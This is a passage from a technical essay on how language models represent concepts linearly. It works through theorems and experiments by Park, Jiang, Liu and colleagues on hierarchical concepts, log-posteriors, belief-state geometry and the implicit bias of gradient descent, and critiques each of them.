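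So a component can be nonzero only if all the concepts in its set are neighbours of each other. In the three-concept graph, the sets whose components can be nonzero are the empty set, the three single concepts, {royal, female} and {royal, French}. The components for {female, French} and for all three concepts are zero.

For binary concepts, each component is one fixed vector w_H, for a set H, multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on the values of the concepts in H. Switching from male to female cancels every component that doesn't involve gender and doubles the rest:

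Δ(c) = 2 × ( sum over the sets H that contain gender of ± w_H )

The signs depend on c, but the vectors w_H do not. A concept's difference vectors therefore lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the number of sets of mutually adjacent concepts that include that concept. This count includes the set with only the concept itself.

Royalty is at the centre of the example graph and belongs to three such sets: {royal}, {royal, female} and {royal, French}. The log-odds of royal to common in the data have the same pattern.

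| Pair | Log-odds of royal to common |
|---|---|
| king, man | −0.239 |
| queen, woman | −1.492 |
| roi, homme | −2.436 |
| reine, femme | −3.689 |

Being female lowers the log-odds by 1.253 in either language, and being French lowers them by 2.197 for either gender. Three numbers therefore determine all four log-odds. If the independences hold in every context, the same relation holds between the difference vectors, so the vector for "reine" minus "femme" can be computed from the other three. If the graph had a line between gender and language, the fourth log-odds could take any value, and the four vectors could span four dimensions.

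Gender belongs to only two of the sets, {female} and {royal, female}, so "queen" minus "king" equals "reine" minus "roi", and "woman" minus "man" equals "femme" minus "homme", but the differences for royals don't equal those for commoners. The four words for each social rank form a parallelogram, and the sides of the two parallelograms need not be parallel. Trager and colleagues describe the same pattern for context vectors with two inputs that are independent given a third.

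How far the bound is below 2^k depends on how the neighbours connect to each other.

| How the k neighbours connect | Bound | With k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the concept is the centre of a star) | 1 + k | 13 |
| In a chain | 2k | 24 |
| Each with every other | 2^k | 4,096 |

LLaMA-2's token vectors have 4,096 entries, so with 12 neighbours a bound of 2^k no longer restricts them, while the bound for a star still rules out nearly every dimension. If a neighbour has n values instead of two, each set that includes it counts n − 1 times.

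The bound requires positivity and spanning. Positivity means that every combination of concept values has a token with positive probability. A softmax model gives every token positive probability, so it meets this condition if every combination has a token. However, the independences must then hold exactly even among tokens that the context rules out, and accurate prediction does not ensure this. Spanning means that the context vectors span the whole space. If they span only part of it, the bound applies only to the projection of the difference vectors onto that part.

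The graph also has to describe the concepts within each context, and this graph may differ from the one for the text as a whole. In the earlier example of news articles and fairy tales, the line between royalty and gender is unnecessary if the genre is clear from every context. A context can also add a line that the overall graph lacks, as in the example about the prize.

The dimension can be lower still if each context provides separate evidence about each concept. Such a context can make a token more likely to be female, or more likely to be royal, but does not change how the two concepts depend on each other. The inner product of the context vector with a joint component, such as w_H for {royal, female}, is then the same in every context. If the context vectors span the space, every vector with this property is a multiple of a single vector v, which stored the base rate in the log-odds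 theorem. All the joint components are therefore multiples of v, so a concept's difference vectors lie in a plane, however many neighbours it has.

In the three-dimensional model, for example, the two gender differences, (−0.847, 0, 1) and (0.405, 0, 1), differ only by a multiple of v = (1, 0, 0), so removing the first entry makes them equal. Dependence between concepts therefore need not reduce linearity much. In this case it adds at most one direction, and more are needed only if contexts change the dependence. Jiang and colleagues also found linear encoding in simulations with randomly generated graphs, which led them to look for a further cause in gradient descent.

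### Concepts nested inside other concepts

Some dependencies make certain combinations of concepts impossible. Every mammal is an animal, so no token is a mammal but not an animal, and the corresponding log-odds are infinite. "Dog", for example, has no counterpart that differs only in not being an animal. Interaction components can't describe this case because they require a token for every combination.

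In their 2025 paper on hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues treat a concept as a set of tokens. One concept is subordinate to another if the other's set contains all its tokens, so mammal is subordinate to animal. They distinguish features, such as whether a token is an animal, from contrasts, such as mammal against bird. A contrast is subordinate to a feature if both its sides are, so dog against cat is subordinate to mammal.

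Making an animal more likely also makes a mammal more likely, so the vector for "animal" can't leave the probability of "mammal" unchanged. Park and colleagues instead require that adding the vector to a context raise the probability of an animal without changing the odds among animals, such as a mammal against a bird or a dog against a cat. This splits the dependent concepts "animal" and "mammal" into two questions: whether the token is an animal and, if so, which kind.

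Their first theorem follows from the log-odds identity. Adding a vector ℓ to the context changes the log-odds of "cat" over "dog" by ℓ · (g(cat) − g(dog)). For the odds to stay the same, "cat" and "dog" must have the same inner product with ℓ, and so must all other animals. By the same argument, the tokens that aren't animals must all have the same inner product with ℓ. Since only differences between token vectors matter, we can move the origin so that this second inner product is zero. If ℓ has length 1, its inner product with every animal token is then a positive constant b. Multiplying ℓ by b gives the concept a vector with a definite length, so we can add and subtract concepts.

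The second theorem concerns angles, so it needs a choice of inner product. Park and colleagues use one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, and that lets them treat token vectors and context vectors as members of the same space. They estimate it by whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the token vectors an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. Since the "animal" vector must not change the odds of a bird against a mammal, it has a zero inner product with the difference between their token vectors. In the shared space, this becomes a statement about concept vectors:

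- The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to "mammal" minus "animal".
- It is also perpendicular to "bird" minus "mammal".
- "Animal" minus "plant" is perpendicular to "bird" minus "mammal".
- Along a chain such as animal, mammal, dog, the step from the first to the second is perpendicular to the step from the second to the third.

The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part. Park and colleagues represent a concept with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the polytope whose corners are the values' vectors. These four values form a tetrahedron whose edges are perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

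*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on feature extraction, restates the result as "conditional orthogonality", meaning that concept vectors from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. This holds only if each lower-level vector is the step from the concept above it, such as "mammal" minus "animal". The full vectors for "mammal" and "animal" have a positive inner product because the "mammal" vector includes the "animal" vector. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Park and colleagues expect them to have difficulty separating "animal", "mammal" and "bird", whose vectors overlap, and suggest searching for the steps instead. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that standard sparse autoencoders fail to recover the structure of synthetic hierarchies, while one that picks directions one at a time, subtracting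 each before choosing the next, preserves it.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues used WordNet's categories to test the theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in that vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words have nearly the same value, well separated from the values of other words.

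Park and colleagues estimated each noun category's vector from 70% of its words, then tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they randomly reassigned the token vectors to words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. The vectors therefore capture something that the words in a category share.

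They then added the vector for a contrast to the context vectors and measured the change in log-odds for that contrast and for a subordinate one. The table shows the average and standard deviation of these changes over pairs of tokens.

| Added contrast | Change in its own log-odds | Subordinate contrast | Change in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
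| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The subordinate contrasts barely change on average, but individual pairs change more. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds of one reptile over one mammal by 3.4, whereas the theorem requires the odds to stay the same for every pair. Park and colleagues expect some variation because training is unlikely to find exact representations. The log-odds identity implies that the changes are the same in every context, so this experiment tests how the token vectors are arranged, not how the model processes text.

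To test perpendicularity, Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The cosine, which is zero for perpendicular vectors, was close to zero across the noun hierarchy but far from zero when they replaced the parent with a random category. Lee and colleagues object that this comparison is nearly trivial. If a random vector r is perpendicular to the child's vector, its inner product with the step from r to the child is minus the squared length of r, which can't be zero. If r and the child's vector have equal length, the cosine is −0.71.

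In a more demanding control, which used the randomly reassigned token vectors, the cosines were still close to zero even though the categories no longer had any meaning. This happened because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, so both estimates used the same vectors. To break this overlap, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% of the words for each category. The cosines then stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the reassigned ones.

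A simple calculation gives a similar figure. It assumes that all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and that a category's vector is the average of its sampled words. The parent's sample misses 30% of the child's sampled words, so if the parent has twice as many words as the child, the cosine is −0.24. The cosine doesn't drop this way for real categories because the missing words resemble the sampled ones. This control supports the theory, but for much the same reason as the test on held-out words.

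### Made-up categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the perpendicular vectors and the polytopes are trivial consequences of whitening and high dimension. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each and got similar plots. Random, untrained token vectors also produced similar plots.

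Their theoretical argument starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all token vectors perpendicular, and the theorem's conclusions hold for any hierarchy one invents. In their example, the tokens are the letters a to f. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is a "lant" while b is a "nant". If the token vectors have length 1, the vector for "blegg" is the average of those for a, b and c. Its inner product with "lant" is 1/3, which is also its squared length, so it is perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg". (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, for which this inner product is 1 − 3 = −2. With the length that Park and colleagues prescribe, the example works.)

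Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But the cosine of two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that the relations should still hold approximately.

The objection is decisive for the polytopes, because a handful of vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron. Finding one is therefore no evidence about meaning. The objection also shows that perpendicularity between a parent and the step from parent to child is weak evidence when the estimates for the two share words.

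Another of their tests, which found that the vectors for joy and sadness are nearly perpendicular, is less convincing. They argue that opposites should point in opposite directions, but Park and colleagues' vectors represent features, and a word for sadness lacks the feature "joy" just as "table" does. By Park and colleagues' theorem, both words have an inner product of zero with the "joy" vector, so this result is not a counterexample.

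Invented categories should also fail the test on held-out words, because unrelated objects have nothing in common that would extend to a new member. The randomly reassigned vectors failed it for this reason. The similarity between siblings is also hard to attribute to whitening. In Gemma-2B, categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, tend to have similar vectors, and the similarity disappears after reassignment. This similarity is an additional fact about the trained model and doesn't follow from the theory, although Park and colleagues present it as a prediction because both vectors contain the "animal" vector. In the invented example, "lant" and "nant" both contain "blegg", but their remaining parts have an inner product of −1/3, which cancels the shared 1/3.

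Word co-occurrence could explain this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* predicts that word vectors vary most along directions that separate broad categories, and less along directions that separate the finer categories within them. It reports this pattern in word2vec and language models. Suppose "dog", "cat", "eagle" and "parrot" each occur near themselves at 2 times the chance rate, near the other word in their class at 1.5 times, and near words in the other class at 0.25 times. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of these ratios has the same entry for every word. The second, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates mammals from birds and has an eigenvalue of 3. The last two, with eigenvalues of 0.5, separate "dog" from "cat" and "eagle" from "parrot".

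In word vectors built from these eigenvectors, coarse differences are perpendicular to fine ones. This follows from the symmetry of the rates and doesn't require one concept to stay fixed while another changes. If "dog" occurred near words for birds more often than "cat" did, the difference between "dog" and "cat" would tilt towards the difference between mammals and birds. The paper therefore concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

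These results concern single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a multi-token name such as "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player". The paper instead fits a linear map from the child concept's vector at an earlier layer to the parent concept's vector at a later one. It treats successfully recovering or steering the parent as weaker evidence than a test of whether an edit stays consistent with the rest of the hierarchy.

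## Context vectors as linear functions of log-posteriors

The theorems so far restrict how concepts depend on each other, or how a model's log-odds vary between contexts. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) drop both restrictions. In their account, concepts are discrete and can depend on each other in any way, and the context vector is approximately a linear function of log-posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities of each combination of concepts given the context. The argument builds on an older result about how far a model's output probabilities determine its vectors.

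### What the output probabilities determine

Choose a reference token y₀ and d other tokens, where d is the number of entries in a context vector. Write the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) as the columns of a square matrix G. By the log-odds identity,

Gᵀ f(x) = r(x)

where r(x) lists the log-odds of each chosen token over the reference token. If no difference is a weighted sum of the others, G has an inverse, so

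f(x) = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ r(x)

The context vector is therefore an exact linear function of token log-odds, whatever the text is about. Researchers call the existence of such tokens the diversity condition.

A second model with the same output probabilities and the same number of dimensions has the same log-odds, so a single matrix M turns its context vectors f̃(x) into those of the first model: f(x) = M f̃(x) for every context x. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved this in 2021. M is invertible if the context vectors also span the whole space.

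The three-dimensional model for dependent concepts meets the condition, because its differences from "man", (0.405, 0, 1), (−0.827, 1, 0) and (−1.674, 1, 1), span the space. The three-dimensional model for independent concepts fails it, because the difference for "queen" is the sum of those for "woman" and "king", so the differences span only a plane. In that model, adding a multiple of (1, 1.386, 0.405) to any context vector changes no prediction, and the multiple could vary arbitrarily from context to context.

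Marconato and colleagues extend the result to such cases and to pairs of models with different numbers of dimensions. They separate the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities from the parts that don't. In any two models with equal probabilities, the parts that affect the probabilities are linearly related and have the same number of dimensions. The other parts can differ arbitrarily.

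It follows that some linear properties hold in every model with given output probabilities or in none. Their main example involves appending a question to a text. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q the question "What is the written language?" A model represents q linearly if a single matrix B and vector a work for every text:

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + a

A linear probe on f(s) can then predict the answer the model would give if asked. Substituting f = M f̃ gives the same equation for the second model, with M⁻¹BM in place of B and M⁻¹a in place of a. If the diversity condition fails, the result covers only properties of the parts that affect the probabilities. The result never covers angles, because a linear map can change them.

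For properties of this kind, then, we still need to explain why the probabilities have the required pattern, which the result doesn't do. The result also assumes exactly equal probabilities. Marconato and colleagues point out that trained models may not satisfy this assumption, since a fixed number of dimensions limits what they can express.

### From token log-odds to concepts

Liu and colleagues replace the token log-odds with log-posteriors of concepts. In their model, a combination of concept values c generates both the context x and the next token y, and the two are independent given c. Several combinations can produce the same text. By Bayes' rule, every combination satisfies

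p(y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | c) / p(c | x, y)

They take logarithms and average over the combinations, weighting each by p(c | y), its probability given the token alone. The left-hand side doesn't depend on c, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the same equation for the reference token gives

f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )
= sum over c of ( p(c | y) − p(c | y₀) ) log p(c | x)
+ a constant − ( h(y, x) − h(y₀, x) )

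where h(y, x) is the weighted average of log p(c | x, y). The constant depends on the two tokens but not on the context. With d equations of this form and an invertible G, one can solve for the context vector:

f(x) = A × (the list of log-posteriors) + b − a remainder

The columns of A correspond to combinations of concepts. Everything so far is exact if no probability is zero, so the claim of linearity depends on the remainder, which comes from h.

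### When the remainder vanishes

The remainder is exactly zero if each token determines its combination of concepts, as Jiang and colleagues assume. That combination then has probability 1 given the token, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", the log-odds of two tokens are therefore the difference between two log-posteriors. This holds even if the concepts depend on each other and the context is uncertain, whatever the form of the dependence or the degree of uncertainty.

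To cover ambiguous tokens too, Liu and colleagues instead assume that the context and token together make one combination nearly certain, with probability 1 − ε. They argue that the remainder vanishes at ε = 0, because the certain combination again has a log-probability of 0. But h also gives weight to other combinations that could have produced the token, and their log-probabilities are then minus infinity.

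Suppose, for example, that royal women are called "queen" half the time and "monarch" half the time, that royal men are called "king" or "monarch" equally often, and that half of royals are women. A context establishes that someone is royal, with a small probability ε of being male. The table compares the true log-odds of "monarch" over "queen" with the value from the formula without its remainder.

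| ε | True log-odds | Formula without the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

The formula gets worse as the context leaves less uncertainty. "Monarch" is equally compatible with a man and a woman, so the formula puts half of the word's weight on the log-posterior for a man, which goes to minus infinity as the context rules out a man. A different matrix would fit this one example, but no matrix works if royalty is uncertain as well, because the probability of "monarch" is then proportional to the sum of two posteriors, and the logarithm of a sum isn't a linear function of the logarithms.

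Two further conditions are meant to control the remainder when ε is small but not zero. The first requires the total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences, to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. But the same differences multiply the log-posteriors in the main term, so if those log-posteriors are of order log ε, the condition makes the main term vanish along with the remainder. When the result is exact, the distance between tokens with different concepts is 1, the largest possible value.

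The second condition is that log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ for every combination c, with δ going to zero. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals the log-odds of y over y₀ given c, minus their log-odds given x. When the condition holds, the log-odds in any two contexts that share a possible combination therefore differ by at most 2δ. In the limit, such contexts have the same token log-odds and, by the diversity condition, the same vector. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to combinations relevant to the context, but their proof requires it for every combination that has nonzero probability given the reference token.

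The approximate theorem therefore holds mainly where there is little left to represent. The exact case is more useful, but it requires the one-to-one relation between tokens and concepts that the theory was meant to avoid.

### From combinations to single concepts

Even an exact linear relation to log-posteriors doesn't give each concept a direction, because there is one log-posterior for each combination of concept values. Fourteen binary concepts have 16,384 combinations, four times the number of dimensions in LLaMA-2. Liu and colleagues call the linear map invertible in the abstract on the conference website, but it can't be with so many combinations. The abstract in the paper omits the word "invertible".

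For royalty and gender, let r be 1 for royals and 0 for commoners, and let s be 1 for women and 0 for men. Any posterior over the four combinations can be written as

log p(r, s | x) = constant + r λ₁(x) + s λ₂(x) + r s ω(x)

Here λ₂ is the log-odds of female to male among commoners, λ₁ is the log-odds of royal to common among men, and ω is how much the log-odds of female to male rise from commoners to royals. The constant has no effect on the context vector. Each row of A combines differences between two probability distributions, which sum to zero, so adding the same number to all log-posteriors changes nothing. This leaves

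f(x) = b + λ₁(x) v₁ + λ₂(x) v₂ + ω(x) v₃

with three fixed vectors. If royalty and gender are independent in every context, ω is zero, and changing only the evidence for gender moves the context vector along v₂. It is enough for ω to be the same in every context, since it can then be absorbed into b. This is why gender had a direction in the context vectors of the earlier example with dependent concepts, but not in the token vectors. If ω varies, the context vector also moves along v₃.

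Liu and colleagues try to derive independence from near-certainty about the concepts given the context alone. As the probability of one combination approaches 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the product of its marginals goes to zero. But this divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, weighted by the posterior, so errors in the probabilities of rare combinations barely affect it, even though the formula uses the logarithms of those probabilities.

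Suppose a context gives a royal woman a probability of 97% and each of the other three combinations of status and gender a probability of 1%. The log-odds of female to male are log 97 = 4.57 among royals and 0 among commoners, so their difference, ω, is 4.57. If the three small probabilities fall to 0.01% each, the divergence falls from 0.028 to 0.0007, but ω roughly doubles, to 9.21. Status and gender can therefore be independent when one combination is nearly certain, but they don't have to be.

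It also excludes many ordinary contexts, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which doesn't specify the ruler's gender. The log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues relies on contexts like this one, so the two explanations depend on opposite kinds of context.

To show that a binary concept has one direction, Liu and colleagues assume that the two contexts in a counterfactual pair are about equally certain. This smaller gap in the proof is easy to close because the assumption is unnecessary. Once the posterior factors, only the concept's log-odds matter, and any change in them moves the context vector along the same line.

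### Simulations and language models

To test the theory with known concepts, Liu and colleagues generated binary concepts from random directed graphs and turned them into scrambled binary data. They hid one observed variable at a time and trained a small network to predict it from the others. They then used logistic regression to predict the concepts from the network's vectors. With three concepts, accuracy rose as they added observed variables, which made the concepts easier to infer. The concepts also remained linearly classifiable with four to eight concepts and denser graphs. But linear separability is a weak condition, so these results are little evidence of whether the vectors are linear in log-posteriors.

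For language models, they used the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' experiments, including gender (52 word pairs) and French versus Spanish (180 pairs). For each concept, they computed the average difference vector, trained a logistic regression to tell the two sides apart, and compared the classifier's direction with the difference vectors. The matrix of inner products was close to the identity, meaning each concept's classifier lined up with its own difference vector and much less with the others. This held for Pythia, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. It also held when they used separate halves of the word pairs for the two directions, but disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

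These results show that the directions generalize to new words, but not that they come from log-posteriors. A classifier that separates two groups tends to point roughly along the difference between their averages, and unrelated directions in such high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. Any theory that gives each concept its own direction would therefore predict a similar matrix.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions of their theorem. They scaled the outputs of the 27 classifiers to add up to one and treated the result as a posterior. Total variation distances were between 0.08 and 0.29, and multiplying them by |log ε| gave values below 0.09, which they take as evidence that the remainder is negligible. But the theorem requires an ε close to zero, where |log ε| is large, and their estimate from the most certain 5% of inputs was 0.7473. The product is small because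 an ε this close to one makes |log ε| small. The scaling also treats the 27 concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be both French and plural.

### Concept Component Analysis

If context vectors are linear in log-posteriors, it should be possible to extract the concepts from them. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, ConCA, as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. They recognize that the joint log-posterior isn't a suitable target. Computing a single concept's log-posterior from it requires exponentiating the entries, adding up those that share the concept's value and taking the logarithm, which no linear map can do. Their theorem therefore states that the context vector is approximately linear in the log-posteriors of the individual concepts.

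The proof derives this from the near-certainty of the concepts given the context, measured by their entropy, and again relies on a small Kullback–Leibler divergence to factor the logarithms. A second problem is that the lemma meant to remove the remainder concerns log p(c | x) instead of log p(c | x, y), so it shows that the main term vanishes, and that term carries the information about concepts.

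ConCA can still be a useful method. It is an autoencoder with 32,768 features and a linear encoder followed by a normalization step, whereas sparse autoencoders apply a nonlinear function. Its features stand for log-posteriors, and a log-posterior of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, so a sparsity penalty that pushed features towards 0 would mark concepts as present. ConCA instead penalizes an approximation of each feature's exponential, which stands for a probability.

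Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and several sparse autoencoders on last-layer vectors from Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, using 200 million tokens of text. For each of the 27 concepts, they measured how strongly the best-matching feature correlated with a supervised probe. The correlations averaged about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA and 0.60 to 0.70 for the autoencoders. ConCA also did better on nearly all of the eight classification tasks with shifted data, but its advantage on 113 tasks with few training examples wasn't statistically significant.

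Picking the best of 32,768 features can produce high correlations by chance when there are few words. In Liu and colleagues' earlier tests with the same measure, their autoencoder scored highest on possessive pronouns (0.97 to 0.995), a concept with only four word pairs. Chance should help both kinds of method, so it doesn't by itself explain ConCA's lead. Another result fits the theory less well. When the researchers limited the range of the vectors so they could use the true exponential, the correlation on the smallest Pythia model was about 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the approximation.

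They also tested the conditions more directly. Token differences in three Pythia models spanned essentially all dimensions, which supports the diversity condition, although the last few directions were weak and inverting G would amplify errors there. For near-certainty, they measured the entropy that a probe left about each concept. It was mostly below 0.15 bits in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters (1 bit is complete uncertainty). They measured each concept separately, on words chosen to express it, but the theorem needs low entropy for all concepts jointly. With 0.15 bits each, 27 concepts could have a joint entropy of up to about 4 bits.

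### Probabilities instead of logarithms

Experiments on simpler data suggest that transformers encode a different quantity linearly. Shai and four co-authors first reported this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and influences each token. One of these models, Mess3, has three states, so a posterior over its states is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible contexts form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict the posterior probabilities from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The regression recovered the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training.

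How a vector represents single concepts depends on whether it is linear in probabilities or in their logarithms. The probability that someone is female is the sum of the probabilities of all female combinations. If a vector encodes the joint posterior linearly, each concept's probability can therefore be read out along a single direction, however strongly the concepts depend on each other. This requires many dimensions, one fewer than the number of combinations. If the vector is linear in log-probabilities, independent concepts add up, but dependent ones require extra terms such as ω.

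A network can save dimensions by keeping a separate posterior for each concept, which loses no information if the concepts are independent given the tokens so far. In their experiment with five hidden processes, Shai and colleagues recovered all five posteriors from the network's vectors by linear regression. They then linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. The hidden states became correlated, but their joint posterior still factored into five parts, and transformers again represented those parts separately. Recurrent networks did too, though larger ones did so less cleanly.

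The two accounts apply to different places in the network, since the log-odds identity covers only the vector that enters the softmax. A network could track probabilities in its middle layers and convert them to logarithms near the end. But Shai and colleagues also found separate parts at the output of the last block, where little computation remains before the softmax. The five processes together used 12 dimensions there.

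The output probabilities alone would explain that number. Each token combined the outputs of five processes, three with three possible values and two with four. When the processes are independent given the context, the token's log-probability is a sum of five terms, one per process, so token log-odds vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. Counting dimensions at the last layer therefore can't show whether the vectors there are linear in probabilities or in their logarithms.

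A good regression fit may also fail to show whether a context vector is linear in the log-odds or in the probability. Between 20% and 80%, a probability and its log-odds are almost perfectly correlated, so a vector linear in one is nearly linear in the other. The two diverge near certainty, where going from 99% to 99.99% changes the probability by about 0.01 but doubles the log-odds, from 4.6 to 9.2.

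## How gradient descent aligns concept directions

The theorems so far derive directions from probabilities, but they don't fully explain why difference vectors align. Log-odds rarely match in real text, and even when they do, a model can predict almost perfectly while its full difference vectors are nearly perpendicular. Yet when Jiang and colleagues trained small models on concepts with randomly generated dependence, the difference vectors were almost parallel. The researchers attribute this alignment to the training algorithm.

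Gradient descent starts from random vectors and repeatedly changes every entry by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. When many solutions fit the data equally well, the path of gradient descent determines which one the model reaches. Its tendency to reach certain solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

### A classification problem inside next-token prediction

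Take two contexts that settle gender and leave everything else open: "She is a", with the context vector w₁, and "He is a", with the context vector w₀. Let Δ be the difference vector "queen" minus "king". By the log-odds identity,

p̂(king | "She is a") / p̂(queen | "She is a") = exp( −w₁ · Δ )

p̂(queen | "He is a") / p̂(king | "He is a") = exp( w₀ · Δ )

Both ratios are zero in the data. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps raising w₁ · Δ and lowering w₀ · Δ. A classifier with weights Δ learns to separate female contexts from male ones in the same way. The difference "woman" minus "man" must separate the same two contexts.

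Jiang and colleagues show how large the inner products must become. In the earlier example, 20% of tokens are royal and gender is independent of royalty, so "queen" has a probability of 0.2 after "She is a", as does "king" after "He is a". If the model gets every probability right to within 0.0001, the inner product of Δ with w₁ − w₀ must be above 15. The base rate of gender contributes far less, so learning the near-zero probabilities should mostly determine the direction of Δ.

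But a large inner product doesn't determine a direction. In the earlier four-dimensional model, both gender differences had an inner product of 20 with w₁ − w₀, yet the two differences were 82 degrees apart. The rest of the argument depends on how gradient descent reaches large inner products.

### When the context vectors are fixed

Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues holds the two context vectors fixed and trains only the difference vectors. (In the published version, Jiang and colleagues number Theorems 4, 12 and 5 as 3.3, C.2 and 3.4.) The loss is the sum of the ratios above over all gender pairs:

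L = sum over pairs of [ exp( −w₁ · Δ ) + exp( w₀ · Δ ) ]

As training continues, the cosine between any two difference vectors approaches 1.

Each pair has its own term in the sum, so the proof can treat each pair as a separate problem. These problems differ only in their starting points. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a loss of this kind converges to the maximum-margin direction, wherever it starts. Here, that direction is the unit vector that maximizes the smaller of its inner products with w₁ and −w₀. All pairs have the same w₁ and w₀, so they converge to the same direction.

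One can see the mechanism in a single step, which adds

η [ exp( −w₁ · Δ ) w₁ − exp( w₀ · Δ ) w₀ ]

to Δ, where η is the step size. If Δ classifies "She is a" less securely than "He is a", the first exponential is larger and the step adds more of w₁, which evens out the two margins. When w₁ and w₀ have the same length, the maximum-margin direction is that of w₁ − w₀, the context difference for gender. With unequal lengths it can be quite different. For w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, −3), it is (3, 1), while w₁ − w₀ is (1, 3), 53 degrees away.

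The four-dimensional model represents "She is a" as (1, 0, 10, 10) and "He is a" as (1, 0, −10, −10). If the two gender differences start at (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1, 0.1), they point in opposite directions. Each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to the third and fourth entries of both vectors. When the log-odds reach 10, the vectors are (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6), and the angle between them is 23 degrees. So gradient descent from a small start doesn't produce the nearly perpendicular arrangement, even though that arrangement predicts equally well.

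Gradient descent never removes the initial disagreement of 0.1, because that disagreement doesn't affect either context vector. The vectors align only because their shared part grows, and this growth is slow because each step is proportional to the remaining error. Halving the angle again, to 11 degrees, requires log-odds of 20, which takes about 22,000 times as much training.

The theorem requires only that the context vectors w₁ and w₀ differ, which is slightly too weak. If w₁ = 2w₀, no vector has a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other. The loss then has a finite minimum, and any initial misalignment between the difference vectors remains. This hardly matters in practice, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost never point in the same direction.

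### When both sides train

In a real model the context vectors change too. Theorem 12 covers the simplest case, with two vectors u and v and the loss L = exp(−u · v). The loss can approach zero in many ways, for example if u and v stay 60 degrees apart and become very long. Each step of gradient descent adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v, so

u + v is multiplied by 1 + ηL

u − v is multiplied by 1 − ηL

The sum u + v keeps its direction and grows without limit, while the difference u − v shrinks, so u and v turn towards their initial sum. The theorem requires that ηL is below 1 at the start and that u and v do not point in exactly opposite directions. Starting from u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), with a step size of 0.5, the cosine between u and v rises from 0 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.93 in the first three steps.

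Theorem 5 combines the two results. The loss is the same as in Theorem 4, but w₁ and w₀ are now trainable. At the start, all the vectors must be perpendicular to each other, the two context vectors must have the same length, and so must all the difference vectors. (Jiang and colleagues state one common length for all of them, but their proof allows the two sides to differ.) Random vectors in many dimensions come close to meeting this condition. The symmetry of the starting point then persists, so all pairs have the same error ℓ at every step. Writing W for w₁ − w₀, each step makes two changes:

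- It adds ηℓW to every difference vector.
- It adds 2ηℓ times the sum of all the difference vectors to W.

Gradient descent adds the same vector to all the token difference vectors, so they align with each other. Their sum and W reinforce each other in the same way as u and v, so the token differences also align with the context difference. Jiang and colleagues call this a "matched representation" of the concept, in which one direction serves for both tokens and contexts.

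These equations have an exact solution when there are two pairs, the vectors start at length 1, and the steps are very small. The table shows the cosines when the wrong word's probability has fallen to a given fraction of the right word's.

| Wrong word relative to right word | Cosine between the two token differences | Cosine between token and context differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | 0 |
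| 1/10 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
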